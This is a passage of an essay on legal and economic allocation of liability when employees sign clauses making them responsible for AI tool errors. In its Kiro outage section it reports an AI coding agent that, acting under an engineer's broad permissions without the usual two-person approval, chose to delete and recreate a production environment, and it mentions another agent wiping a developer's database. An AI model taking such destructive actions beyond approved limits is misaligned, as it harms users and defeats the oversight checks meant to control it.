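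The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the case, *Uber Technologies Inc. v. Heller* (2021), calls the result predictable given the steep upfront costs. Justice Russell Brown agreed with the result but not with the majority's use of unconscionability. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Uber Technologies Inc. v. Heller* (2020), he would have struck down the clause because it denied Heller access to justice. Brown's approach depends little on how Heller came to agree, so even a driver who had read every word and consulted a lawyer could rely on it.

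Heller's position resembles the analyst's because neither form stated how much the person could lose. Heller could in principle have looked up the fee before he clicked, but the analyst had no way to find out how often her agent makes expensive mistakes.

### Looking past the written terms in England

English judges have less freedom to strike out a harsh term because English law has no general doctrine of unequal bargaining power, as Lord Hodge noted in *Times Travel*. In employment cases, though, they sometimes don't take the written terms at face value. In *Autoclenz Ltd v Belcher* (2011), a company's paperwork described 20 car cleaners as self-employed subcontractors who could send substitutes and refuse work, but the company expected them to turn up and do the work themselves. The UK Supreme Court held that courts should consider the parties' relative bargaining power when deciding whether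 a document reflects what they really agreed. The cleaners were therefore entitled to the minimum wage and holiday pay.

*Uber BV v Aslam* (2021) took this further. Under Uber's terms, its drivers were independent businesses that contracted directly with passengers, and Uber was only their booking agent. Lord Leggatt, writing for a unanimous court, looked at what Uber did instead of starting from those terms. He reasoned that Parliament protects workers because employers can dictate terms to them, so it would make no sense to let those terms decide who gets the protection. Uber set the fares, restricted contact between drivers and passengers, and logged drivers out of the app for a time if they turned down too many trips. The court held that the drivers were workers, despite the terms they had accepted on their phones.

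Both cases were about who has statutory rights, and an analyst in Leeds is already an employee. They don't give an English court a general power to cancel her promise to repay. She could still use the reasoning in *Autoclenz*. Her form describes someone who reviews every figure before it goes out. If the agent sends figures before she can see them, and her usage target leaves no time to check the rest, she has a good argument that the form misdescribes the job she and her employer actually agreed on. An English court might be reluctant to accept that argument, because it ordinarily holds people to documents they have signed.

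### Scoring two AI clauses

We can apply the sliding scale to two invented clauses. In the first, the analyst agrees to check AI output for errors before sending it to a client. In the second, she promises to repay her employer for any loss caused by an error in AI output she uses.

Suppose a judge scores how unfairly an agreement was made and how unfair its terms are, each from 0 to 5, then multiplies the scores and refuses to enforce any clause that reaches 5. No court uses numbers, and this threshold is invented, but multiplying shows, as adding would not, that a zero on either score saves the clause. In Fuentes's case, the way the agreement was made would score 5. The agreement would survive if its terms scored 0, but it would fail if a judge found them even slightly unfair and scored them 1. *Kho* also appears to score 5 for how the agreement was made and 1 for its terms.

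The analyst's employer could present either clause in a hurried or a careful way. In the hurried version, it blocks her software on a Monday morning until she clicks to accept, while a client waits and she has nobody to ask and no copy to keep. This version scores 4. In the careful version, it gives her a week, a plain explanation with an example in dollars, and an hour with a lawyer at its expense. This version scores 1 rather than 0 because she must still accept the clause to keep her job.

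| Clause | Unfairness of terms | Careful signing (1) | Hurried signing (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check AI output before sending it | 0 | 0: enforce | 0: enforce |
| Repay any loss from an AI error | 5 | 5: refuse, narrowly | 20: refuse |
| Repay up to $500 after skipping a check | 2 | 2: enforce | 8: refuse |

The duty to check scores 0 because her job already requires that care, and her employer could order it without her agreement. If she has to check 200 answers a month without enough time, the score might rise to 1. Even if she signed in a hurry, the total would be only 4, and the duty would stand. A judge might still think it unfair to fire her for missing an error under those conditions, but unconscionability would give her no remedy.

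The promise to repay scores 5 partly because it has no limit and applies even to errors that no careful person would have caught. The employer also chose the agent, decides how much she uses it and keeps the savings, while promising her nothing. Even if expensive mistakes are rare, the promise could cost her a large part of her salary. *Armendariz* lets employers defend a one-sided term by showing a genuine business need for it. Making staff careful would be a weak justification here, because discipline already gives them a reason to be careful and the threat of a debt can't help them find an undetectable error.

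The careful version is the closest call. A judge could reasonably score the terms at 4, perhaps because the employer offered a large bonus, and enforce the promise. The employer would have a stronger case with the milder clause in the last row, under which the analyst pays up to $500 if she skips a check that she had time to make. That is also the only one of the three clauses whose enforceability depends on how she signed.

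The employer's choice of wording also matters. If it keeps the vague phrase "solely responsible for accuracy", it may get only a duty to check, which is enforceable but won't recover the $120,000. Spelling out the debt removes the surprise but makes the harshness of the term obvious. Some statutes void such a promise outright, so under those the judge doesn't need to apply the scale.

An employer may decide to include the promise anyway. The worker has to prove unconscionability, normally after her employer has demanded the money, and many workers will pay or resign before the case reaches court. If a case does get there, California law allows the judge to strike out the promise and enforce the rest of the agreement, so the employer may lose only a term it was never entitled to. In *Armendariz*, the court refused to enforce the rest because unfairness ran through the whole agreement. The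 prospect of that outcome deters an employer less when it writes an AI policy than when it writes an arbitration agreement, because it can still require staff to check their figures even if a judge throws out the entire document.

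## Which AI losses a signature can move

Nineteenth-century courts treated taking a job as agreement to bear the risk of accidents, so employers did not need a signed form. Judges and legislatures have since removed most of that rule for bodily injury, but they have done less about the other losses an AI tool can cause. The effect of the analyst's click therefore depends on which loss her employer wants to move to her.

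### When staying meant accepting the danger

Nicholas Farwell drove engines for the Boston and Worcester Rail Road at two dollars a day, more than he had earned in his previous job as a machinist. In October 1837 his train ran off the track at a switch that a colleague had allegedly left in the wrong position, and a wheel crushed his right hand. In *Nicholas Farwell vs. The Boston and Worcester Rail Road Corporation* (1842), Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw of Massachusetts held that the railroad owed Farwell nothing. Shaw reasoned that a person who takes a paid job also takes on its "natural and ordinary risks", and that the law presumes his pay allows for them.

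Shaw also thought workers could keep each other safe by reporting careless colleagues and quitting if the employer did nothing. Farwell's side objected that an engineer has no influence over a switchman in another department. Shaw answered that courts would find it extremely difficult to say where one department ended and the next began.

Shaw gave no opinion on whether the railroad would have been liable for a defective engine. An AI agent that gets premiums wrong is more like a defective engine than a careless switchman, so even in 1842 his ruling would not have settled who was liable for its errors.

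A related defence, assumption of risk, applies where an injured person knowingly accepted the danger. Holmes (1900) applied it in *Lamson v. American Axe & Tool Co*. Lamson painted hatchets and hung them on a rack to dry. When the company put in new racks, he told the superintendent that the hatchets were now likely to fall on him, and the superintendent replied in effect that he could use the racks or leave. A hatchet later fell on him. Holmes ruled that Lamson "stayed and took the risk," even though he had stayed partly because he feared losing his job.

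England's highest court had already decided a similar case the other way. Smith held a drill for two men with hammers while a crane swung stones over his head. According to E-Law Resources' *Smith v Baker & Sons [1891] AC 325*, he knew this was dangerous and complained, but kept working, and a stone fell on him. The House of Lords held that working on with knowledge of a danger does not by itself bar a claim. Whether a worker has agreed to the risk is a question of fact, and Legal Helpdesk Lawyers' *Smith v Charles Baker & Sons [1891] UKHL 2* reports that the Lords found no evidence that Smith had. By the same reasoning, an analyst who uses an agent she knows makes mistakes has not, by that alone, agreed to bear the resulting losses.

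The defence survived in England for cases where the employer has done nothing wrong. Atiyah's *Causation, Contributory Negligence and Volenti Non Fit Injuria* (1965) discusses two brothers, both experienced workers, who tested detonators in a quarry without taking shelter, against safety regulations and the instructions of their employer, ICI. Both were hurt, and one sued ICI over the other's part in the accident. The lower courts halved his damages because he was also at fault, but the House of Lords awarded him nothing. Several judges mentioned that ICI's pay system gave the men no incentive to take short cuts. An employer that tells staff to submit 200 AI queries a month, and leaves them no time to check the answers, does give them that incentive.

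### What replaced consent

American states began to replace lawsuits over workplace injuries with workers' compensation in the 1910s. An injured worker receives medical care and part of her wages without proving that her employer was careless. In return, she usually can't sue the employer. Her knowledge of the danger doesn't normally affect her benefits, and states generally don't let her waive them in advance.

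Under a federal act of 1908, interstate railroad workers kept the right to sue. *Koshorek v. Pennsylvania Railroad Company* explains that the original act left assumption of risk as a full defence unless the railroad had broken a safety statute. Congress amended the act in 1939 to bar the defence wherever the railroad's negligence had contributed to the injury. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Tiller, Executor, v. Atlantic Coast Line Railroad Co* (1943) held that the amendment had removed "every vestige" of the doctrine from the act.

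Later that year, in *Owens v. Union Pacific*, the U.S. Supreme Court considered a subtler version of the argument, that a worker who takes the job knows in general that such accidents happen and so chooses in advance to bear them. The Court found this inconsistent with the statute. The analyst's open-ended statement relies on much the same idea.

Under the railroad act, juries compare each side's fault. FindLaw's *Contributory negligence; diminution of damages* sets out that a worker's own negligence reduces her damages in proportion but does not bar her claim. If she suffers $100,000 of harm and is 30% to blame, she recovers $70,000. If assumption of risk still applied, she would recover nothing. The jury must also consider what the railroad did wrong, which it could skip if her consent settled the matter.

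A similar comparison would suit the analyst's case. A jury could blame her a little for missing the wrong figures and her employer much more for letting the agent send them unreviewed. But neither the 1939 amendment nor workers' compensation applies to a wrong premium. The amendment's text, published on govinfo, covers only suits over a railroad employee's injury or death, and workers' compensation covers injury and illness.

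The two kinds of loss also fall on different people at first. Lamson himself was hurt, so a court that rejected his claim left the loss with him. The $120,000 loss falls first on the client, and the employer needs a legal ground for moving it to the analyst. Assumption of risk doesn't provide one, because it only defeats a claim by the person who was hurt.

### Injury to the worker

Suppose the AI tool controls a warehouse robot, and the employer has staff sign a release covering injuries. Section 195 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts treats such a term as unenforceable if it exempts an employer from liability for negligently injuring an employee at work. It also treats as unenforceable any term that exempts someone from liability for harm they cause intentionally or recklessly. The rule applies whether or not the worker read the form, had a lawyer or could have found another job.

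Under Britain's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business similarly cannot use a contract term or notice to exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by negligence. It can exclude liability for other losses, such as damage to property, only if the exclusion is reasonable. The Act also says that agreeing to such a term, or knowing about it, does not in itself prove that a person voluntarily accepted the risk. The House of Lords reached a similar conclusion in the case of Smith and the crane.

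These rules help less with strain from software that sets the pace of work. In *Consolidated Rail v. Gottshall* (1994), the US Supreme Court rejected a claim by Alan Carlisle, a railroad employee who had a breakdown after long shifts under stressful conditions. The Court held that under the federal railroad act, a worker can recover for negligently caused emotional distress only if she suffered a physical impact or was in immediate danger of one. States differ on whether workers' compensation covers a purely mental injury. A worker who signs away a claim for strain may therefore give up very little, because in many places she had no claim.

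### Harm to outsiders

The client never saw the analyst's checkbox. Its claim is against the employer, which sold it the service and may have broken their contract by sending wrong figures. The employer may also be vicariously liable, meaning legally responsible to outsiders for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work.

Shaw explained this second rule in *Farwell* because he had to show why it did not cover an employee hurt by a coworker. A business that acts through servants must conduct its affairs without injuring others, so it pays when a servant's carelessness harms a stranger. He thought a contract could settle which risks the employer and employee each bore, but a stranger has no such contract. A worker's promise to her employer therefore can't reduce what the employer owes to a client.

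Careful instructions do not free an employer from liability either. In *Limpus v. London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus company had given its drivers written orders not to race or obstruct rival buses. One driver obstructed a rival and caused a crash, and the company was still liable because he was doing its business, though badly. The same applies to an employer whose AI policy tells staff to check every figure. The client has an easier case than the claimant in *Limpus*, because the analyst was using the tool her employer had approved and required.

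Kiplinger's *Employee Misuse of AI Can Expose Your Business to Civil Liability* (2026), by the lawyer Jeffrey Verdon, warns businesses that this principle covers employees who rely on biased AI output or put personal data into unsecured tools. A company can also be liable when no employee handled the output. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The sum was only a few hundred dollars, and a small-claims tribunal doesn't bind other courts, but the reasoning was conventional.

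An employer that wants to owe the client less can negotiate that with the client. Their service agreement could cap the employer's liability at, say, a year's fees, and the client could bargain over the term. That would limit the employer's exposure far more than having every analyst click to accept the risk.

The client could try to sue the analyst as well, because an employer's vicarious liability doesn't replace the employee's own. But American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial loss, and the employer has more money, so the client would have little reason to sue the analyst.

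### The employer's own loss

Once the employer has paid the client, it may want the money back from the analyst. The English authority on such claims is *Lister v. Romford Ice and Cold Storage* (1957). Martin Lister, a lorry driver, reversed into his father, who worked for the same company. The company's insurers paid the father and then sued the son in the company's name. The House of Lords held, by three votes to two, that the son had broken an implied term of his employment to drive with reasonable care and had to reimburse the company.

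Lister had signed no promise to repay. His liability came from a duty of care implied in employment contracts, and American common law has traditionally allowed employers to bring similar claims. So an employer might sue the analyst whether or not she clicked. But it would have to prove that she was careless, which could be difficult if the agent had used last year's premiums without mentioning the missing file. A signed indemnity would matter most for errors like this, which a careful person would also have missed and which she therefore has the least reason to pay for.

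British insurers were uncomfortable with *Lister* and agreed among themselves not to bring claims like that one except in cases of collusion or wilful misconduct. That agreement does not bind an uninsured employer. German labour courts limit how much an employer can recover. An employee normally pays nothing for slight negligence, a share of the loss for ordinary negligence, and the full loss only for gross negligence or worse. An employer can't use a contract to make this scale harsher.

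California law comes close to reversing *Lister*. Section 2802 of the state's Labor Code requires an employer to cover an employee's necessary losses and expenses that result directly from doing her job or following instructions. Section 2804 makes any agreement to waive this protection "null and void". If the client sued a California analyst over work she had done as instructed, her employer would ordinarily have to cover her defence and any judgment, even if she had freely agreed to bear those losses herself.

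The California employer has one reply, section 2865, which makes an employee liable for loss she causes through a "culpable degree of negligence". An analyst who sent out figures after the agent had warned her they were wrong might be liable. One who made an ordinary mistake while meeting a weekly AI target has a much better case that the loss resulted from doing her job.

Elsewhere, wage law often stops employers from taking the money out of her pay. New York bars employers from deducting their losses from a worker's pay, even if the worker consents in writing, and from collecting the same money as a separate payment. Federal law allows some deductions from hourly workers' pay, but they can't take it below the minimum wage. If the analyst is salaried and exempt from overtime, the employer can lose that exemption by docking her salary for poor work. In a 2006 letter about damaged equipment,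 the US Department of Labor said that making such employees pay out of pocket has the same effect.

British law gives consent more effect. An employer may deduct a loss from wages if the contract allows it or the worker agreed in writing beforehand, but an agreement signed after the error does not authorize a deduction for it. Shop workers have extra protection, since deductions for cash or stock shortages can't exceed a tenth of the gross pay due on a given payday. The wording and date of an analyst's form could therefore matter much more in Leeds than in Los Angeles.

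### Professional sanctions

A lawyer who files a document with a court vouches for it under the court's rules, and she can't transfer that duty to her firm or to a software company. The duty stays with her even when her employer provides the tool, as in *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025). Rudwin Ayala, a lawyer at the large American firm Morgan & Morgan, used the firm's in-house AI platform to add case law to a filing. Eight of the nine cases he cited did not exist. The judge fined him $3,000 and removed him from the case. Two other lawyers had not read the filing, but their signatures were on it, and the judge fined them $1,000 each.

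The judge could sanction Ayala because he had signed the court filing. A written promise from Morgan & Morgan to take all responsibility for its software wouldn't have changed that, although the firm might then have had to reimburse him the $3,000. The federal rule on such filings also makes a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional, so a firm can't count on its lawyers' promises to protect it from sanctions.

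An AI policy can still help a firm. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama publicly reprimanded three lawyers from Butler Snow and disqualified them from a case after one of them added false citations from ChatGPT. She did not sanction the firm, because she found it had acted reasonably to prevent this by warning its lawyers about AI and requiring approval before they used it. She would have been harder to persuade if the firm had set them a weekly usage target.

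Most benefits analysts have no licence that depends on signing off figures. If a senior actuary certified the figures, her professional body could discipline her under its own rules and would have no reason to consult her employer's AI policy.

### Discipline

An at-will employer can dismiss the analyst without a signed form, so her click matters mainly as evidence that she had notice, if someone later reviews the dismissal. Under a union contract that requires just cause, arbitrators commonly ask whether the worker had notice of the rule and of the consequences of breaking it. A British tribunal deciding whether a dismissal was fair would also consider what the employer had told her.

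The signed form could also affect unemployment benefits. Many states deny benefits to workers dismissed for misconduct and follow the definition in *Boynton Cab Co. v. Neubeck* (1941), where the Wisconsin Supreme Court defined misconduct as wilful or substantial disregard of the employer's interests. An isolated careless mistake does not meet that definition. A signed policy helps an employer show that a worker deliberately ignored a rule, but it doesn't make an oversight deliberate.

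Notice also carries much less weight if hardly anyone follows the rule. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* reports a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells code-checking software. Although 96% did not trust AI-written code to be functionally correct, only 48% always checked it before committing it to a project. If half the analysts in a department skip the check and their manager knows it, an employer that punishes only the one whose error reached a client is punishing bad luck as much as carelessness. An arbitrator would probably take that into account.

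### The Kiro outage

The best-documented dispute over who was to blame for an AI agent's actions at work involves Amazon. The company launched Kiro, a coding agent, in July 2025 and encouraged its staff to use it, although some engineers preferred rival tools such as Claude Code. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* reports that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports the same goal and adds that Amazon tracked adoption closely.

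In mid-December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, went down for 13 hours. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let the AI agent Kiro make changes, and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". According to Gizmodo, Kiro normally needed two people to approve its changes. This time it was working with an engineer who had unusually broad permissions, and the system treated the agent as an extension of that engineer, so it could go ahead without approval.

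When the Financial Times published the story in February 2026, Amazon blamed "user error, not AI error". It told the newspaper that AI's involvement was a coincidence, that Kiro asks for authorization by default, and that the engineer's permissions had been broader than expected.

Amazon then published a rebuttal. It said the outage had affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. It blamed a "misconfigured role", which it said could have caused the same problem with any developer tool or a manual change. TechTarget noted that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

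Amazon also called the newspaper's report of a second AWS outage "entirely false". According to the newspaper, the company had admitted to another incident but insisted that it did not affect any AWS service that customers use. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the incident had happened in a part of Amazon outside AWS. The two sides seem to have disagreed mostly about which part of the company the incident happened in.

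Amazon's rebuttal confirmed one new rule, which requires peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. The Stack pointed out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a "peer" or whether the rule covers access by an AI agent.

A second dispute followed in March, after Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in a week, one of which kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. According to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), an internal document for a meeting about the incidents originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, but somebody deleted the phrase before the meeting. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, reportedly planned to make junior and mid-level engineers get a senior engineer's sign-off on AI-assisted changes (Rogelberg, 2026, *Proceed with caution*).

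Amazon has confirmed the peer-review rule but denied introducing the senior sign-off rule, which comes from a press report. It said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon again called this user error, but added that its own systems had let the error do more damage than they should have.

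By October 2026 Amazon was warning its engineers against using AI for its own sake. Some employees had reportedly run agents on pointless tasks to climb an unofficial usage leaderboard, which the company shut down in May. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes a memo by Terk Terkowitz, a vice president, telling engineers that work which does not benefit from AI is "a finding, not a failing". He wanted them to document the reasons and tell their managers. An engineer criticized for declining to use an agent could cite this memo. But Terkowitz kept the usage metrics and encouraged managers to look at both their lightest and heaviest users, so a light user may still have to explain why she uses AI so little.

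### The nearest human

"User error" may well accurately describe the December outage. Somebody gave the engineer too much access, and a person with that access could have deleted the environment by hand. But the term does little to identify who should have prevented the outage. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at another company, told TechTarget that engineers should generally not be able to run commands in production without peer review, whether or not they use AI. Amazon responded to the outage by requiring that review.

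In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes the wider pattern, in which a human operator who had only limited control absorbs the blame for a failure. This protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off the pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, and the indirect reading the operators relied on misled them. Managers had also known about clogged filters for weeks and kept the reactor running. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects to blaming them alone, because designers, managers and regulators had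 shaped what they could see and do.

Her examples illustrate the pattern but don't show how common it is, and the Amazon engineer fits it only partly. Amazon didn't name the engineer, press accounts mention no punishment, and the company changed its procedures. The engineer may also have had real control, since Kiro requests authorization by default. An analyst whose agent sends figures before she sees them has much less control.

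Control can also disappear gradually. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an Amazon engineer who said people now rely on AI so heavily that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". It also describes Alexey Grigorev, a developer whose agent wiped out years of his course data. He blamed himself for letting it carry out changes from start to finish. That was fair, because he had chosen the tool and how often it had to ask him before acting. The analyst chose neither. Her employer wrote "solely responsible" into her form before anything had gone wrong, whereas Elish mostly describes operators being blamed after an accident.

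### Who pays the $120,000

Assume that the client's claim is valid, that the analyst is an ordinary at-will employee in the United States, and that she agreed only to the sentence making her solely responsible for accuracy.

| Loss | Who normally bears it | What her click changes |
|---|---|---|
| The client's $120,000 | The employer | Nothing |
| The employer's loss after paying the client | The employer, less any insurance or recovery from the vendor | Very little, because the sentence does not promise repayment |
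| Her job or promotion | The analyst | It helps prove that she knew the rule |
| A professional sanction | Whoever holds the licence and signed the work | Nothing |
| An injury from using the tool | Mostly the employer, through workers' compensation | Nothing |

The employer pays the client the $120,000. Even if the employer could prove that the vendor broke their contract, the $30,000 cap on the vendor's liability would leave the employer $90,000 short. The employer's professional liability insurance might cover much of the rest. Such policies often insure employees too, and an insurer generally can't sue someone it insures to recover what it has paid.

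The analyst would owe money only in fairly narrow circumstances. Her employer would have to prove that she was careless, or replace the sentence with an explicit promise to repay, in a state that allows employers to recover such losses from staff. The promise would then have to survive an unconscionability challenge.

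## The economic case for allocating risk by contract

An economist might object that the law makes an explicit promise to repay too hard to enforce. The analyst may prefer a higher salary with the risk of the AI agent's errors to a lower salary without it, and her employer may gladly pay more to avoid that risk. If so, a court that refuses to enforce their agreement blocks a trade they both wanted.

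This is a serious objection because people differ in how much risk they will bear. An analyst with savings and confidence in her own checking might accept a risk for $1,000 a year that a colleague with three children would refuse at any price. A rule that leaves every loss with the employer treats the two alike, so the analyst who would accept the risk cannot earn the extra $1,000.

### Higher pay for riskier work

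The idea that pay makes up for the drawbacks of a job goes back at least to Adam Smith. In *Wealth of Nations* (1776), he wrote that tailors earned less than weavers because tailoring was much easier, and that goldsmiths and jewellers earned more than many equally skilled workmen because customers trusted them with precious materials. If the analyst's employer trusts her with clients' money and makes her answer for it, Smith would expect it to pay her more.

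Economists now call such extra pay a compensating wage differential. Kniesner and Viscusi (2022), in *Compensating Differentials for Occupational Health and Safety Risks*, describe how a market could match workers to jobs this way. Employers that would find it expensive to make their workplaces safer offer higher wages instead and attract the workers who mind danger least, while employers that can reduce danger cheaply do so, pay less, and attract the most cautious workers.

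Researchers estimate the extra pay by comparing the wages of similar workers in jobs with different death rates. They usually divide the extra annual pay by the extra annual risk of death and call the result the value of a statistical life. Kniesner and Viscusi put it at $11 million for the United States in 2019 dollars. In 2019, a worker in private industry had about a one in 25,000 chance of dying on the job, so the estimate implies that she earned about $440 extra that year for the risk.

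Kniesner and Viscusi also report that workers judge these risks fairly well. In a 1984 study of chemical workers, for example, the workers' estimates of their own risk matched the industry's recorded injury rate. Not everyone has to be well informed, because the wage depends most on the worker who is only just willing to take the job.

### Coase's cattle and the cheapest avoider

Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, argued that if bargaining costs nothing, people will reach the same use of resources whoever is legally liable. In his main example, a rancher's cattle trample a neighbouring farmer's crops, and a third steer would destroy another $3 worth. If the rancher has to pay for damage, the third steer costs him $3. If he doesn't, the farmer will offer him up to $3 not to keep it, so he gives up $3 by keeping it. Under either rule, he keeps the steer only if the extra meat is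 worth more than $3 plus his other costs, though the rule does affect which of them ends up richer.

Coase thought it was a mistake to ask whether the rancher or the farmer had caused the damage, since it took both the cattle and the crops to produce it. Similarly, the client lost $120,000 because an agent produced wrong figures and an analyst missed them. If she and her employer could bargain at no cost, they would find the cheapest way to prevent such errors, no matter whom her form made responsible. Coase recognized that real bargaining has costs, and that a court's decision can change the outcome when those costs exceed the gain from a deal.

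Where the law initially places a loss matters more when people can't easily bargain. Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* argues that accident law should reduce the combined costs of accidents and of avoiding them as far as fairness allows. This favours placing a loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) proposes asking which party was better placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the comparison.

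For some AI errors, that party is the worker. If the agent lists a client's premium as $52,000 when it should be $5,200, the analyst can notice in seconds, whereas her employer would have to pay a second person to look. If such errors never had consequences for her, she might stop looking. Holding her partly responsible is therefore efficient, although a reprimand or a small capped payment could be enough to keep her attentive.

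She is a poor choice to bear the risk of the error in which the agent used last year's premiums without reporting that a file was missing. Whoever configures the agent could make it report missing files, probably with little effort. "Solely responsible for accuracy" covers both errors, so it makes her responsible for the second, which she could hardly have avoided.

### A $100 safeguard

Suppose an AI tool has a 2% chance each year of causing a $10,000 loss, which makes the expected annual loss $200. A safeguard costing $100 a year would cut the chance to 0.5% and the expected loss to $50. The safeguard is worth buying because it reduces the expected loss by $150 a year, which is more than it costs.

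If the employer is liable, it will buy the safeguard, because doing so lowers its expected cost from $200 to $150. If the worker has instead agreed to bear the loss and knows the true risk, she asks for $200 in extra pay without the safeguard and $50 with it. The employer then saves $150 in wages by buying the safeguard, which is more than its $100 price, so it buys it again. The employer takes the same precaution whoever is liable, as Coase would predict.

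The result changes if workers think the risk is a tenth of its true size. They ask for only $20 without the safeguard and $5 with it. The employer would spend $100 to save $15 in wages, so it doesn't buy the safeguard.

| Who bears the loss | Employer's yearly cost without the safeguard | With the safeguard | Does the employer buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | $200 | $150 | Yes |
| Worker who knows the risk | $200 | $150 | Yes |
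| Worker who sees a tenth of the risk | $20 | $105 | No |

The employer saves $130 a year in the last row compared with the first. The worker gets $20 for taking on a $200 expected loss, so she is $180 worse off. The $50 difference is waste, because nobody bought a safeguard that was worth more than it cost.

Workers don't need perfect information for the market to work here. If they see a fraction *b* of the true risk, the employer saves *b* × $150 in wages by buying the safeguard, so it will buy it whenever *b* is more than two-thirds. If workers instead think the risk is twice its true size, the employer would pay up to $300 for a safeguard worth only $150.

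The example also assumes that the worker can see whether the employer has bought the safeguard, that she has $10,000 to cover a loss, that her own care doesn't affect the chance of a loss, and that her pay rises by the full amount she asks for. Finally, it assumes that both sides are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average loss and are indifferent between paying $200 for certain and facing a 2% chance of losing $10,000.

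Few workers are risk-neutral about losing $10,000. Economists often model this caution by assuming that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of money, so each extra dollar matters less than the one before. On that assumption, a worker with $50,000 would ask for about $223 to take the risk. A large employer can spread such losses over thousands of workers, so it can treat each worker's risk as a cost much closer to $200. The employer would therefore do better to keep the risk than to pay her $223 to take it, unless making her liable also made her noticeably more careful.

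Workers' compensation provides some evidence for this. Kniesner and Viscusi report that workers accept lower wages for hazardous jobs when injury benefits are more generous, and that wages fall by more than the benefits cost the firm. Workers who understand a risk will accept lower wages to have their employer insure them against it. If the analyst's employer can shift its risk to her without raising her pay, she has probably misjudged the risk or lacks the power to bargain over it.

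### Whether pay really rises with risk

The evidence that employers pay for danger is weaker than the $11 million figure suggests. In a review of the research, *Non-Wage Amenities*, Mas (2025) describes a report that the US Environmental Protection Agency commissioned in 2003. Its researchers analysed three datasets in many ways and found that small changes produced very different estimates of the price of risk. Many estimates were negative, which would mean that employers paid less for dangerous work.

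Lavetti and Schmutte's 2018 study, which Mas considers unusually careful, shows how much the estimated extra pay for risk depends on the method. Without adjustments, jobs with an extra one in 1,000 yearly chance of death paid about 16% less, probably because less skilled workers tend to end up in riskier jobs. Once the researchers adjusted for education, occupation and similar factors, these jobs paid about 32% more. Adjusting for lasting differences between individual workers cut the premium to about 4%, and also adjusting for differences between employers raised it to about 19%.

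Mas also thinks published estimates agree with each other partly because researchers and journals prefer results that look reasonable. Kniesner and Viscusi acknowledge this bias and say their $11 million figure is consistent with estimates that correct for it. They also point out that studies using a more complete census of workplace deaths give more consistent results. But in *Compensating Wage Differentials in Labor Markets* (2023), Lavetti still writes of "persistent credibility challenges" in this research.

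Changes imposed from outside are a better test, though studies of them are rare and have mixed results. After Germany banned indoor smoking, the daily earnings of people with small part-time jobs in bars and restaurants fell by 2.5%, as the theory predicts for a job that has become healthier. In California, randomly chosen safety inspections reduced injuries by 9% without a significant change in payroll.

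Mas concludes that more productive firms tend to offer both higher wages and better conditions. A worker who moves from a bad employer to a good one often gets both a raise and a safer job. So although a premium for risk may exist among otherwise equally good jobs, many of the workers who face the most danger are also badly paid. The Economic Policy Institute's *Risk without reward* goes further, arguing that unequal power and a lack of information each keep workers from bargaining successfully for safe conditions.

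As Hale argued, employers' power over pay depends on how easily workers can get another offer. In *The Long-Term Decline of the U.S. Job Ladder*, Engbom, Baksy and Caratelli (2026) estimate that employed Americans received better-paying outside offers about half as often in 2012–2021 as in 1982–1991. The decline was larger in states where employment had become more concentrated in a few firms and where non-competes were more common. They infer the number of offers from wage data using a model, so the estimate is less direct than a count. But it suggests that many workers would struggle to find an employer willing to match their pay without the unwelcome term.

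This can stop the employer from buying the $100 safeguard even if workers know the true risk. If workers can get only half the extra pay they want, the employer pays them an extra $100 without the safeguard and $25 with it. The safeguard would then save the employer only $75 in wages, so the employer doesn't buy it. An employee who would lose a month's pay by changing jobs may get no extra pay, because leaving would cost her far more than the $200 at stake.

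The analyst is in an especially weak position because the statement arrived after she was hired. Mas notes that wages are slow to adjust, and that pay is more likely to reflect a job's conditions when people change jobs than when conditions change around them. She also lacks the clues that helped the chemical workers. They could see dangerous equipment and remember past injuries, but a costly AI error can look exactly like a correct figure until a client complains. (Even workers who had good information would have to read the statement before they could ask for more pay.)

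Most of these wage studies cover the risks of death and injury. It is unclear whether anyone has measured a pay premium for bearing the cost of an AI tool's mistakes. Researchers would need pay data for similar workers who have and have not promised to repay that cost, and would have to separate the promise's effect from the higher pay that frequent AI users may get for other reasons.

### Insurers and AI exclusions

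Insurers estimate risks for a living and have records of far more losses than any employee, but they are also struggling to price AI risk. Verisk's Insurance Services Office (ISO) drafts the standard wording that most American insurers use for general liability cover. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) reports that ISO introduced optional exclusions in January 2026 for harm "arising out of" generative AI. Lyons explains that insurers have little history of AI losses, and that one faulty AI system can produce thousands of identical claims at once.

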